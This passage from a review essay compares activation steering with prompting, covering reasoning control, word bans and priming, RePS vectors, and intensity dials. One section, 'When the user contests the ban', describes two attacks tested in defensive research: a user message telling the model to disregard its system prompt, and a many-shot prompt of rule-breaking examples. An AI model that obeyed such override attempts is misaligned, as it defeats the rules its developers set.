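The choice of passages matters a great deal. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined SEAL, an earlier method that searches for words such as "wait" and "verify" to find where a model re-checks its work or changes approach. They took 541 paragraphs that SEAL had selected and had the model continue ten times from the point just before each one. At 292 of these points, the behaviour never reappeared. Only 36 produced it in at least eight of the ten runs, so the other 505 (93.3%) were unreliable.

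Zhuang and colleagues model the activation at each point as

h = zδ + μ + ε

where δ is the direction for the habit, z is 1 if the model is committed to the habit at that point and 0 otherwise, μ reflects the context and ε is noise. If the context cancels out in the subtraction, the average difference is pδ, where p is the average probability of commitment. Their estimate of p was 0.167, so the vector contains about a sixth of the possible signal. Raising the steering coefficient doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise too.

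They tested this explanation by steering the model away from re-checking on MATH-500, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens. The model got 42.6% right with the SEAL vector and 49.6% with a vector built from only the 36 reliable points. Five vectors, each built from 36 randomly chosen points, averaged 42.5%, so the gain came from selecting the reliable points rather than from using fewer.

### Reducing re-checking and shortening the reasoning

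Zhuang and colleagues also compared steering with an instruction to "use less reflection". They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, now with a limit of 4,096 tokens. For their final vector, they used the reliable points and removed directions for the question's topic.

| Method on MATH-500 | Correct (%) | Average words | Average re-checking keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
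| No intervention | 60.8 | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| "Use less reflection" | 67.2 | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| SEAL vector | 73.4 | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Final vector | 78.4 | 1,008 | 10.7 |

Steering does better than the prompt on every measure. Zhuang and colleagues infer from this that re-checking is hard to control with prompts, but their results support a weaker claim, since the instruction still removed 38% of the keywords and 28% of the words, compared with 73% and 35% for the final vector. They also chose the vector's strength on separate problems, but reported only one wording of the prompt and acknowledged that they had tried only a few. A prompt that sets a word limit, or tells the model to stop once it has checked an answer, would be a harder test for steering.

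Steering may improve accuracy more by helping the model finish within the token limit than by helping it reason. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the unsteered model's accuracy from 18.2% to 60.8%, so many of its failures at the lower limit must have been unfinished answers. Some answers probably remained unfinished at 4,096 tokens, and a higher limit could shrink steering's lead. Average length can't fully explain the 6.2-point difference in accuracy between the SEAL vector and the instruction, since their answers were almost equally long on average, but the number of answers cut off may still have differed.

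Cai and colleagues found the opposite ranking for length, with the prompt shortening reasoning more than any vector on all three of their models. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt cut reasoning tokens by 41.5% and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 77.0%, while the best vector cut them by only 3.2% and raised accuracy to 81.8%. Differences in how the vectors were built may explain much of the disagreement. Cai and colleagues built theirs from long and short solutions by GPT-5.1, whereas Zhuang and colleagues used activations from the model's own re-checking. A vector aimed at a specific wasteful habit may work better than one aimed at length, but only on a model that has the habit. For shortening reasoning in general, a prompt is still the safer choice.

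### Triggering reasoning with a single feature

Steering can also make a model start reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 school math problems from the GSM8K training set, once with a prompt to answer directly and once with a prompt to think step by step. They looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts. They then raised the activity of each candidate feature separately and kept those that consistently had the desired effect.

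At test time, they raised the chosen features only at the first generated token. One feature was enough in each Llama model, while the Qwen models needed five and the Gemma models ten. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K test problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The steered models received the direct-answer prompt.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
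|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |

The effect is remarkable for a change at one token, especially since it worked against the prompt. Every direct-answer prompt included an instruction not to explain. Qwen's also included instructions to skip intermediate steps and answer in a single sentence, plus a switch meant to turn off its thinking. Steering overrode the instructions and the switch. But a developer who wants reasoning can delete the instruction against it, and the step-by-step prompt was more accurate on five of the six models.

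The benefit of steering here is shorter answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering used 80% fewer tokens than the step-by-step prompt but lost 7.3 points of accuracy. However, that prompt asked for three stages of analysis and a formatted conclusion, which makes long answers likely, and steering was not compared with a prompt asking for a few brief steps. On an R1-trained Llama model, which is trained to reason at length, steering reduced token use on GSM8K by only 6% (651 against 694) and scored 74.8%, against 77.4% for the step-by-step prompt.

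Some of the step-by-step scores may also be too low. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, many answers ended just below 512 tokens, which suggests a length limit. Five of the six models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Truncation is a likelier explanation for these poor results than the one He and colleagues give, which is that GPQA relies only weakly on multi-step reasoning. The R1-trained model, which wrote more than 3,500 tokens per answer, improved from 34.3% to 42.9% with step-by-step prompting and to 41.4% with steering. The same limit may have lowered Qwen's step-by-step scores on GSM8K, and steering came closest to matching the prompt on the Qwen models.

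The feature seems to work largely by changing the first word of the answer. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the most likely first token from numbers and symbols to "Let", as in "Let's". When He and colleagues raised the single feature a few tokens later, it had almost no effect. This fits what Van Deventer and colleagues found about "Okay", and it suggests a simple baseline of forcing the answer to begin with "Let" without changing the activations.

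He and colleagues have some evidence that the features matter beyond the opening. Suppressing 25 of them throughout a step-by-step answer cut Qwen3-4B's GSM8K accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers stayed long. But suppressing 25 features at every token could damage a model in many ways, and a test with 25 unrelated features would show how much of the loss is specific to reasoning.

### Do the gains carry over to other problems?

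The features He and colleagues found with school mathematics also improved direct answers to logic puzzles on five of the six models. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.6%, though the step-by-step prompt reached 77.2%. Difference-in-means vectors from the same mathematics problems transferred poorly, raising Llama's score to 56% and hardly changing the scores of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. In AxBench, sparse autoencoder features did worse than difference-in-means vectors. The features may have done better here because He and colleagues chose them by their measured effect.

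Zhuang and colleagues built a vector from MATH training problems that also raised the MATH-500 scores of two other models with the same architecture, one from 66.2% to 81.6% and the other from 72.6% to 81.2%. This shows transfer between models but doesn't test transfer to a new kind of problem. In Cai and colleagues' tests, gains on MATH-500 did not reliably extend to competition problems.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) did better with a more selective method, described in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. It steers only when the model is unusually unsure how to begin its next step. Using 200 mathematics problems, they sampled 32 continuations at each uncertain point, had a judge model mark which ones made progress, and computed vectors from the differences. They then grouped the vectors by the activations at which they arose.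 On a new problem, the method finds the group closest to the current activation and adds one of its vectors until the step ends.

Zhang and colleagues compared steering with DIPPER, which varies the reasoning prompt between attempts. Steering scored higher on all six mathematics benchmarks with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 70.0% of attempts with steering, 62.5% with varied prompts and 63.3% with neither. On the easier MATH-500, the figures were 95.2%, 94.7% and 94.5%. They also report gains over their baselines in science, coding and commonsense reasoning.

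This is better evidence of transfer than a single fixed vector has produced. Unlike an opening prompt, the method can also respond to trouble partway through a solution. But a program could do this with text too, by detecting the same uncertain moments and inserting a sentence such as "Which approach would make progress from here?" The varied prompts barely changed the model's accuracy, so beating them doesn't show that steering would beat a well-timed hint.

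## Does forbidding a word backfire, and does steering suppress it better?

A prompt has to name a word to forbid it. The instruction "do not use the word Paris" puts "Paris" in the context, where the model can attend to it at every later token. According to the priming hypothesis, this mention makes the model more likely to write the word. Steering adds no text to the context, so if priming is the main reason bans fail, steering should have an advantage at suppression that it lacks when the aim is to add something.

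Bans often fail, but that alone doesn't support the hypothesis that they backfire. A ban backfires if it raises the word's probability, but it can also fail because it lowers the probability too little. To distinguish these cases, we have to measure the probability with and without the ban.

### How often a ban raises a word's probability

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 2,500 prompts in one word, with and without a sentence forbidding the expected answer. Each prompt had one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana accepted a prompt only if a second model gave the intended answer without having seen it.

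Rana's measure of how strongly the model leans towards the word is P0, the probability that the answer begins with it when there is no ban:

P0 = Σ P(v) × P(end | v)

The sum runs over up to eight spellings v of the word, which differ in capitalization and in whether a space comes first. P(v) is the probability that the answer starts with that spelling, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". P1 is the same quantity with the ban in place. Rana also sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted those that contained the forbidden word.

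| P0 | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The curve that Rana fitted to these answers is

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

For a word with P0 = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 14.5), or about 6%. For P0 = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.59), or about 39%. Even at P0 = 1, where the model would be certain to write the word, the curve reaches only 45%. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

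The ban therefore fails most on the words the model was already most likely to write, but it still helps a lot. Rana's figures imply an average P0 of about 0.49 across all prompts, but the word appeared in only about 23% of answers when the model was told to avoid it.

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the banned word appeared when the model always picked its most likely next token. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The ban backfired, raising the word's probability, in 27.2% of the failures and 12.8% of the successes, or about one prompt in six overall. Most failures were cases of weak suppression. In 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, and in the remaining 32.9% it changed the probability little.

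Rana finds the clearest sign of priming in the 1,004 prompts where P0 is below 0.2. The ban failed on 62 of them, and in those failures it raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Much of that rise comes from counting only failures, since a word that starts below 0.2 can hardly become the model's top answer without gaining probability. The failure rate of about 6% is more informative, and it shows that priming happens but rarely turns an unlikely word into the answer.

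Attention patterns don't support the hypothesis either. When the model begins its answer, it attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern is not evidence that priming causes the failures. The first version of the paper sorted failures into types without checking how common the same signs were among successes. The current version corrects this and several measurement errors.

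### Why suppression is weak

At high P0, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes and by only 0.19 in failures. Part of that gap is built into the definition of failure, but Rana's measurements inside the model suggest where the two cases separate. The forbidden word becomes likely only in the last six of Qwen's 28 layers. The model gives each word a score, which it then converts into a probability. In the final layer, the feed-forward network (the part that processes each token's activation separately) adds 12.4 to the forbidden word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracts only 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

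Rana then tested whether the late layers carry the ban's effect. At the position where the answer begins, Rana replaced the activation with the one from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. In the first 18 layers, this changed nothing. When the ban succeeded, replacing the last layer's activation raised the word's probability by 0.38, so that activation had been suppressing the word. When the ban failed, replacing a late activation lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which means the ban had moved the activation towards the word.

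That last result comes from an unrepresentative mix of failures, so it is weak evidence of backfiring. Rana drew 50 prompts from each range of P0, half of them failures where possible, but 438 of the 624 failures have a P0 of at least 0.8. The sample therefore greatly overweights low-P0 failures, in which the probability nearly always has to rise.

If a prompt only weakly suppresses a word, that is a reason to use steering, even if mentioning the word doesn't prime the model to say it. As with trained habits, a developer can raise a steering coefficient but can't raise the force of a sentence. This helps only if the stronger steering doesn't damage the text.

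### Delay and distraction

Rana's model answered right after reading the ban, but in practice a model may have to respect a ban many paragraphs after it appears in the system prompt. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied this with ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 template prompts. Each gives a topic, forbids a word and continues with filler text. In one example, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep" and the filler says that people often raise cows and pigs for food. The filler is up to 1,024 tokens long and can be related text, light grammatical padding or repetition of what came before. They then measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.

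Nearly all the models reportedly showed a rebound, which was strongest soon after the ban. In most models, related text produced the largest rebound and repetition the smallest. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no rebound.

Their definition of rebound makes these results hard to use:

rebound = log₂ p(word after this filler) − average log₂ p(word after the longest fillers)

Both terms come from prompts that contain the ban. A positive value means that the word is more likely soon after the ban than much later, which could happen even if the ban had no effect, because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The size of the rebound also suggests that it reflects more than the ban. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it peaked at about 13 bits, a factor of some 8,000, which is more than anyone would expect a ban to raise a word's probability compared with saying nothing. The filler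 can also make the word more likely. A sentence about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a natural next word whether or not the prompt forbids it.

Mann and colleagues also describe a better measure, which subtracts the word's log-probability with the ban from its log-probability in a matched prompt without one, but their reported results use the first measure. Even the better measure would not separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it, unless the matched prompt mentioned the word too. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and GPT-NeoX-20B, are also base models, which were not trained to obey a ban.

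The text around a ban changes how likely the word is, so a ban that works in a short test may work differently in a long document. Mann and colleagues also switched off the 1,000 or so attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect, with the strongest amplifying heads between layers 12 and 17. They suggest intervening on those heads, which would be a form of steering, but they did not try it.

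### Building a vector against a word

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* that the obvious way to steer a model away from a word made the word more likely. They computed the difference in mean activations between requests that ban the word and the same requests without the ban, then added this vector while the model wrote. When they converted the vector into scores for each token in the vocabulary, the forbidden word ranked near the top.

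This is weak evidence about what a written ban does, though it looks like strong evidence for priming. The vector records only what the ban changes in one layer at the last token of the request. A written ban also leaves its tokens in the context, and later layers can still read the "do not" from them. The vector represents the forbidden word but not the rest of the sentence, which is an example of the limit Cai and colleagues described.

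Stolfo and colleagues solved the problem by computing a vector from about 20 requests to include the word, then subtracting it. They tested this on Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft, and Gemma 2 2B, using questions from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose results a program can check. Without a written ban in the prompt, subtracting the vector significantly increased the share of answers that avoided the word on both models. With a ban, the gain was significant only on Gemma, although they claim in the text that use of the word fell significantly in both settings.

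In one example, the user asks for the steps of a procedure in a business program and forbids the word "step". With the ban alone, the answer ends "By following these steps". Adding the vector changes the ending to "By following this comprehensive guide". So a vector can strengthen a written ban on at least one of two small models, but the evidence that it adds anything to the ban on Phi-3 is weak.

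### RePS

A vector might suppress better if its training included suppression. Wu, Yu and colleagues, several of whom also built AxBench, applied this idea in a training method called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which they describe in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025).

For each concept they had 72 instructions, each with two answers: an ordinary one, y, and one that works in the concept, yᶜ. Ordinary training adjusts the vector to make yᶜ more likely. RePS trains the vector for two jobs at once. When the vector is on, the model should prefer yᶜ to y. When the vector's direction is removed from the activation, the model should prefer y to yᶜ. Writing L for the average log-probability per token of an answer, the two preferences are

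Δ⁺ = β⁺ · L(yᶜ, vector added) − L(y, vector added)

Δ⁻ = β⁻ · L(y, direction removed) − L(yᶜ, direction removed)

and training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), which falls as either preference grows. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y) − log p(yᶜ) in the unaltered model. An answer about the weather that mentions apple trees is very improbable to begin with, and the weight makes training push harder for it. β⁻ usually stays at 1, because the unaltered model already prefers the ordinary answer.

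Removing the direction, which Wu and colleagues call nulling, differs from ordinary ablation in one respect. With w as the vector,

h′ = h − (max(h · w, 0) / ‖w‖²) w

Because of the maximum, nulling only changes activations that point towards the concept. In the earlier example, w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), so h · w = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25. Nulling subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the same as ablation. If h = (−2, −1), which points away from the concept, nulling changes nothing, whereas ablation would move h to (−0.8, 0.6), closer to the concept than before.

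RePS made better vectors for adding concepts. On AxBench's test, the RePS vector beat the prompt in one setting, Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, by 0.756 to 0.698. It lost to the prompt in the other five settings, by up to 0.45.

To suppress a concept, Wu and colleagues applied the trained vector with a negative coefficient rather than using nulling. A negative coefficient can push an activation past zero and away from the concept. They rewrote everyday requests to draw out the concept, then compared the vector with a system prompt, written by GPT-4o mini, that told the model to avoid the concept. They scored the answers as in AxBench, except that they subtracted the usual concept mark from 2. The second and third columns of the table give the results.

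| Model and layer | Ban, concepts | Vector, concepts | Ban, contested rules | Vector, contested rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.205 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.929 | 0.774 | 0.557 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.834 | 0.561 | 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
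| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The written ban beat the steering vector in every comparison, by between 0.19 and 0.60. If naming a concept generally made models produce it, the ban should have done badly here, because it had to describe the concept and the user's request already encouraged the model to produce it. Steering lost even though Wu and colleagues could also adjust the vector's strength. For an ordinary ban that nobody disputes, the default from the first section still applies.

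### When the user contests the ban

The last two columns come from a different test. Wu and colleagues chose 20 rules that a program can check, similar to those in IFEval, and tried to stop the model from doing what each one describes. This time the user's message explicitly asked the model to disregard its system prompt. On the 27B model, the vector scored 0.734 and the written ban scored 0.275.

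The ban did worse on larger models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including instructions to ignore the ban. The ban and the user's message are both text in the context, and the model has to weigh one against the other. A steering vector pushes the same way whatever the user writes. A request for the forbidden behaviour may still overpower the vector, but there is no written ban for the user to tell the model to ignore.

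The vector beats the ban by a large margin on the 12B and 27B models. On the smaller models, the vector scored below the ban at layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, but above it at each model's better layer. A developer could have chosen the better layers in advance, because they had also scored higher in the uncontested test, which used different targets. The vector's lead on the 2B model is only 0.034, though. When Wu and colleagues repeated some of their steering runs with new random seeds, the best scores differed by up to 0.05, so it is safer to call the 2B result a tie.

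The advantage seems to come more from steering in general than from RePS. A vector with ordinary training scored 0.873 on the 9B model at its better layer, 0.728 on the 12B and 0.700 on the 27B, all well above the scores for forbidding the word in the prompt. RePS raised the vector's scores by 0.03 to 0.14.

Wu and colleagues may not have tested the ban in its strongest form. They also tried placing it after the user's message, where it is the last thing the model reads, and expected this to be a stronger defence. It scored lower, with 0.171 on the 12B model and 0.135 on the 27B. In both versions, they joined the ban to the user's text. A model that has learned to rank the developer's instructions above the user's might follow the ban much better, but none of the study's four models, all Gemma models from 2024 and 2025, has learned to do this.

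In a second kind of attack, the prompt contained a long series of questions and answers that all broke the rule, so that the model would continue the pattern. Wu and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-12B, applying the vector only to the last 100 tokens of the prompt and to the answer. As the number of examples grew, the vector held up much better than a ban at the start of the context, but only as well as a ban at the end. A ban at the end had failed against a direct request to ignore it, but it worked here, presumably because it came after all the bad examples. The vector did well against both attacks, which is an advantage because a developer can't know which one is coming. The ban at the end also tended to leak into the model's answers.

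This is the strongest result for steering so far, but it has little to do with priming. The written ban fails because the model follows someone else's instruction instead. In the test with no competing instruction, the ban works better than the vector, even though it names the concept just as plainly.

### Cheaper ways to keep a word out

Rana suggests rewording the ban so that it doesn't name the word, but did not test this. To ban "Paris", for example, the prompt could say "Do not mention any cities" or ask for only general geographic terms. At best, this would fix the 170 failures in which the ban raised the word's probability. If it did so and changed nothing else, the share of Rana's prompts on which the ban fails would drop from 25% to 18%. The other failures would remain because the question itself makes "Paris" likely. Rewording also has drawbacks. A ban on cities rules out much more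 than one word, and a riddle such as "the word that rhymes with 'ferris'", another of Rana's suggestions, works only if the model solves it.

An output filter is more dependable. A program searches the finished answer for the word and asks the model to try again if it's there. If the word appears 44% of the time on a given prompt, the model needs 1.8 attempts on average. But on the 438 high-P0 prompts where the ban failed, the forbidden word still had an average probability of about 0.86, so a second attempt would usually fail too. After a few tries, the program has to give up or tell the model more precisely what to write.

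The developer can also forbid the word during decoding by setting the forbidden token's probability to zero before the model picks each token. This needs no training and works whatever the user says. Van Deventer and colleagues used the same method to stop reasoning models from opening with "Okay".

The program has to cover every spelling of the word, which is why Rana's P0 adds up as many as eight. Many words also consist of several tokens, and blocking the first one would block other words that begin the same way, so the program must track the whole sequence. It can't stop the model from misspelling the word or using a synonym. Since it leaves the activations alone, the model may also begin a sentence whose only natural ending is "Paris", which the program then blocks. Subtracting a vector can steer the sentence elsewhere before then. Whether this produces better text in practice is an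 open question, but it would be easy to test by running both methods on the same prompts and scoring the fluency of the results.

For a single word, then, a few lines of code that block its tokens are a strong alternative to steering. Steering makes more sense for a topic or an attitude, which has no fixed list of tokens to block. Unfortunately, the best evidence for steering comes from rules that a program can check. Wu and colleagues scored those rules with such programs, and a developer could run the same programs on every answer before the user sees it. This filter would catch each violation, but if the model keeps siding with the user against the rule, the filter might reject every attempt and leave nothing to send. Steering changes what the model writes, so using both would probably work better than either alone, with steering making most answers acceptable and the filter stopping the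 rest.

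## Is a steering coefficient a better dial than words such as "slightly" and "very"?

People often want a language model to change its writing by a certain amount. A teacher may want an explanation to be a little simpler, and a company may want its replies to be somewhat more formal. A prompt can express these amounts only with a few vague adverbs. A steering coefficient can take any value, but this gives finer control only if changing the coefficient changes the text by a corresponding amount.

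### How to measure a dial

On a good dial, every step up increases the attribute, equal steps have roughly equal effects, the range is wide, and other attributes stay the same. To test a dial, a developer generates answers at each setting, has a judge rate them, and plots the ratings against the settings to get a calibration curve. Here is an invented curve for a formality dial, with ratings from 0 to 100.

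| Setting | Formality | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 75 | 20 |

The range is 60 points, from 20 to 80. Formality rises on three of the four steps and falls on the last. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of the ratings matches the order of the settings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of settings and d is the difference between a setting's rank and its rating's rank. The ratings for settings 4 and 5 are in the wrong order, so d is 1 for both and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

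Two thirds of the range in ratings comes from the single step between settings 2 and 3. Rank correlation doesn't show this because it uses only the order of the ratings. The slope of a fitted straight line doesn't show it either, because at 16 points per step it is close to the 15 of a dial that rises evenly from 20 to 80. Comparing each rating with that even dial (20, 35, 50, 65, 80) does show the problem, with an average error of 9 points. The dial also lowers warmth by 40 points.

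An average can also hide variation between questions. A setting that gives a rating of 20 on half the questions and 80 on the other half averages 50, even though no question gets a rating of 50.

### Words and numbers in a prompt

*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting and steering on the same ten-level scale. It used 300 questions for each of five attributes: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. Some prompts used adverbs ("a little bit angry", "very angry") and others used hand-picked phrases ("slightly relaxed", "extremely enraged"). The steering method was representation engineering, a form of activation steering.

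Zhou and colleagues measured conciseness by counting words. For every other attribute, they had GPT-4 compare answers in pairs and pick the more intense one, then converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 100 points means GPT-4 picks the higher-rated text 64% of the time. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" belongs to a group averaging 860, "I'm quite upset about this" to one at 1572, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" to one at 2134. They then measured how far the intensity of the answers was from evenly spaced targets, how much it varied between questions at the same setting, and how relevant the answers were.

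Zhou and colleagues conclude that prompting is about as good as steering, if not slightly better. They also find that larger models may give less smooth control. The models and the steering method are now old, but the comparison suits this question because both methods had to hit the same targets.

A newer study of prompting alone suggests that current models usually put the levels in the right order. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters for five levels of an attribute, from 0 to 4. The models wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 inputs for each task, and GPT-4.1 ranked the five answers by comparing them in pairs. For humour, the average rank correlation was 0.94 to 0.95 on Gemma-12B, 0.90 to 0.92 on Qwen-14B and 0.73 to 0.81 on Llama-11B. Swapping two neighbouring levels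 lowers the correlation by 0.1, so Gemma and Qwen typically made at most one such mistake per set.

Clarity was much harder to control. In arguments, its correlation was 0.65 on Qwen, 0.52 on Gemma and −0.02 on Llama. This may be because these models write clearly by default and are poor at being unclear on request. A steering vector might be better at producing unclear writing, although there are few uses for it.

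### Scaling the effect of a phrase

Prompting for different levels of a style can produce answers that are in the right order but too similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, measured this with requests such as "formality: 2/7" on Qwen3-8B. A judge rated the results on the same scale of 1 to 7. If the prompts worked perfectly, each step up in the request would raise the rating by one point. Across 35 style dimensions, each step raised it by only 0.306 points, so going from 1/7 to 7/7 raised the rating by less than two points.

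Their own method raised the rating by 0.576 points per step and had a steeper slope on 30 of the 35 dimensions (29 by another count in the same paper). It doesn't steer activations, however. At each token, the program runs the model with and without a phrase such as "be formal", compares the two sets of output probabilities, and scales the difference:

log p′(x) = log p(x | without) + λ [log p(x | with) − log p(x | without)]

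The phrase has no effect at λ = 0 and its ordinary effect at λ = 1. If adding the word "friendly" to the prompt triples the probability of "Hey" from 0.02 to 0.06, setting λ = 2 triples it twice, to 0.18, while λ = 0.5 raises it to about 0.035. The program then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

This is evidence that a numeric dial can beat numbers written in a prompt, but it doesn't show that the dial has to be a steering coefficient. If anything, it weakens the case for steering, because this method scales an instruction's effect as freely as a coefficient scales a vector's, without contrast pairs or training. It does require access to the model's output probabilities, and generating each token takes two runs of the model plus one for each attribute.

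The steeper slope is also less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues spaced the seven settings evenly over λ from −10 to 10, which puts settings 5, 6 and 7 at about 3.3, 6.7 and 10. They found that the effect levelled off at about 3.3, so the top three settings must have had nearly the same effect. The slider they gave to users runs from 0 to 3, which lies between settings 4 and 5, and the slopes don't show whether the effect rises evenly across that range. The slopes also don't measure text quality, which a λ of 10 could easily damage. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with those of three human raters (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

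Results varied widely by attribute. Switching from the numeric prompt to scaling raised the slope for tension from 0.10 to 0.99 and for anger from 0.17 to 0.81. It lowered the slope for friendliness from 0.34 to 0.10 and for generosity from 0.31 to −0.08, so turning the slider up did not increase generosity.

In a user study, 12 people tried to reproduce target texts using either the sliders or an ordinary chat. They met an average of 3.61 out of 4 criteria with the slider interface and 3.31 with the chat. The slider interface also had menus, switches and highlighting, so the sliders may not account for the whole difference.

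### A calibration curve for steering

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested a steering coefficient on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and applied them to 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. To check their automatic measures, they had a language model rate 250 summaries at each coefficient from 0 to 1. The simplicity ratings give a calibration curve for the readability vector.

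| Coefficient | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The steering coefficient is a decent dial between −1 and 0.5. Simplicity rises at every step, though unevenly (by 0.24, 0.39 and 0.14), and covers most of the scale, while the text stays fluent. Above 0.5, the summaries get no simpler, partly because the unsteered ones already score 0.80 and leave little room for improvement. A coefficient of 5 produces text that is less simple than no steering.

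The comparison with prompts is limited because Braun and colleagues wrote only one prompt to encourage each attribute and one to discourage it, without using "slightly" or "very". The table shows average scores for news summaries from the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters. For readability, it uses the estimated US school grade, where lower means simpler, because the paper's combined score averages this with a measure that rises as text gets simpler.

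| Attribute | Steering −2 | Steering −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering +1 | Steering +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| School grade | 14.29 | 13.72 | 15.15 | 12.58 | 10.35 | 10.24 | 11.10 |

Steering has a much wider range than prompting for topic and sentiment, but only with coefficients of ±2. At ±1, it does about as well as prompting. For readability, prompting has the wider range, and raising the steering coefficient from +1 to +2 makes the text less readable again. Braun and colleagues found that the two methods were equally strong on larger models, because prompting improves more with model size.

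Strong steering can also make a model misstate facts. In one news article, the airline Finnair faced criticism and had to withdraw its claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. With the sentiment coefficient at 1.5, the 1-billion-parameter model wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. That sentence would still score well for positive sentiment and fluency. Prompts hardly affected the quality measures.

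Combining prompting and steering worked best. On Gemma 12B, a prompt for positive or negative sentiment plus a coefficient of ±0.5 moved the average sentiment to about ±0.5. Steering alone needed a coefficient of about ±1.5 to do the same. When a prompt produces most of the shift, the coefficient can stay in the range where steering works well.

### Why the dial fails at high settings

Part of the reason is geometric. Before a layer reads an activation, the model rescales it to a roughly standard length, so mostly its direction matters. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the steering vector has length 1, at right angles to the activation. If we add α times the steering vector and rescale the sum to length 1, its components along the original activation and the steering vector are as follows.

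| α | Part along the steering vector | Part along the original activation |
|---|---|---|
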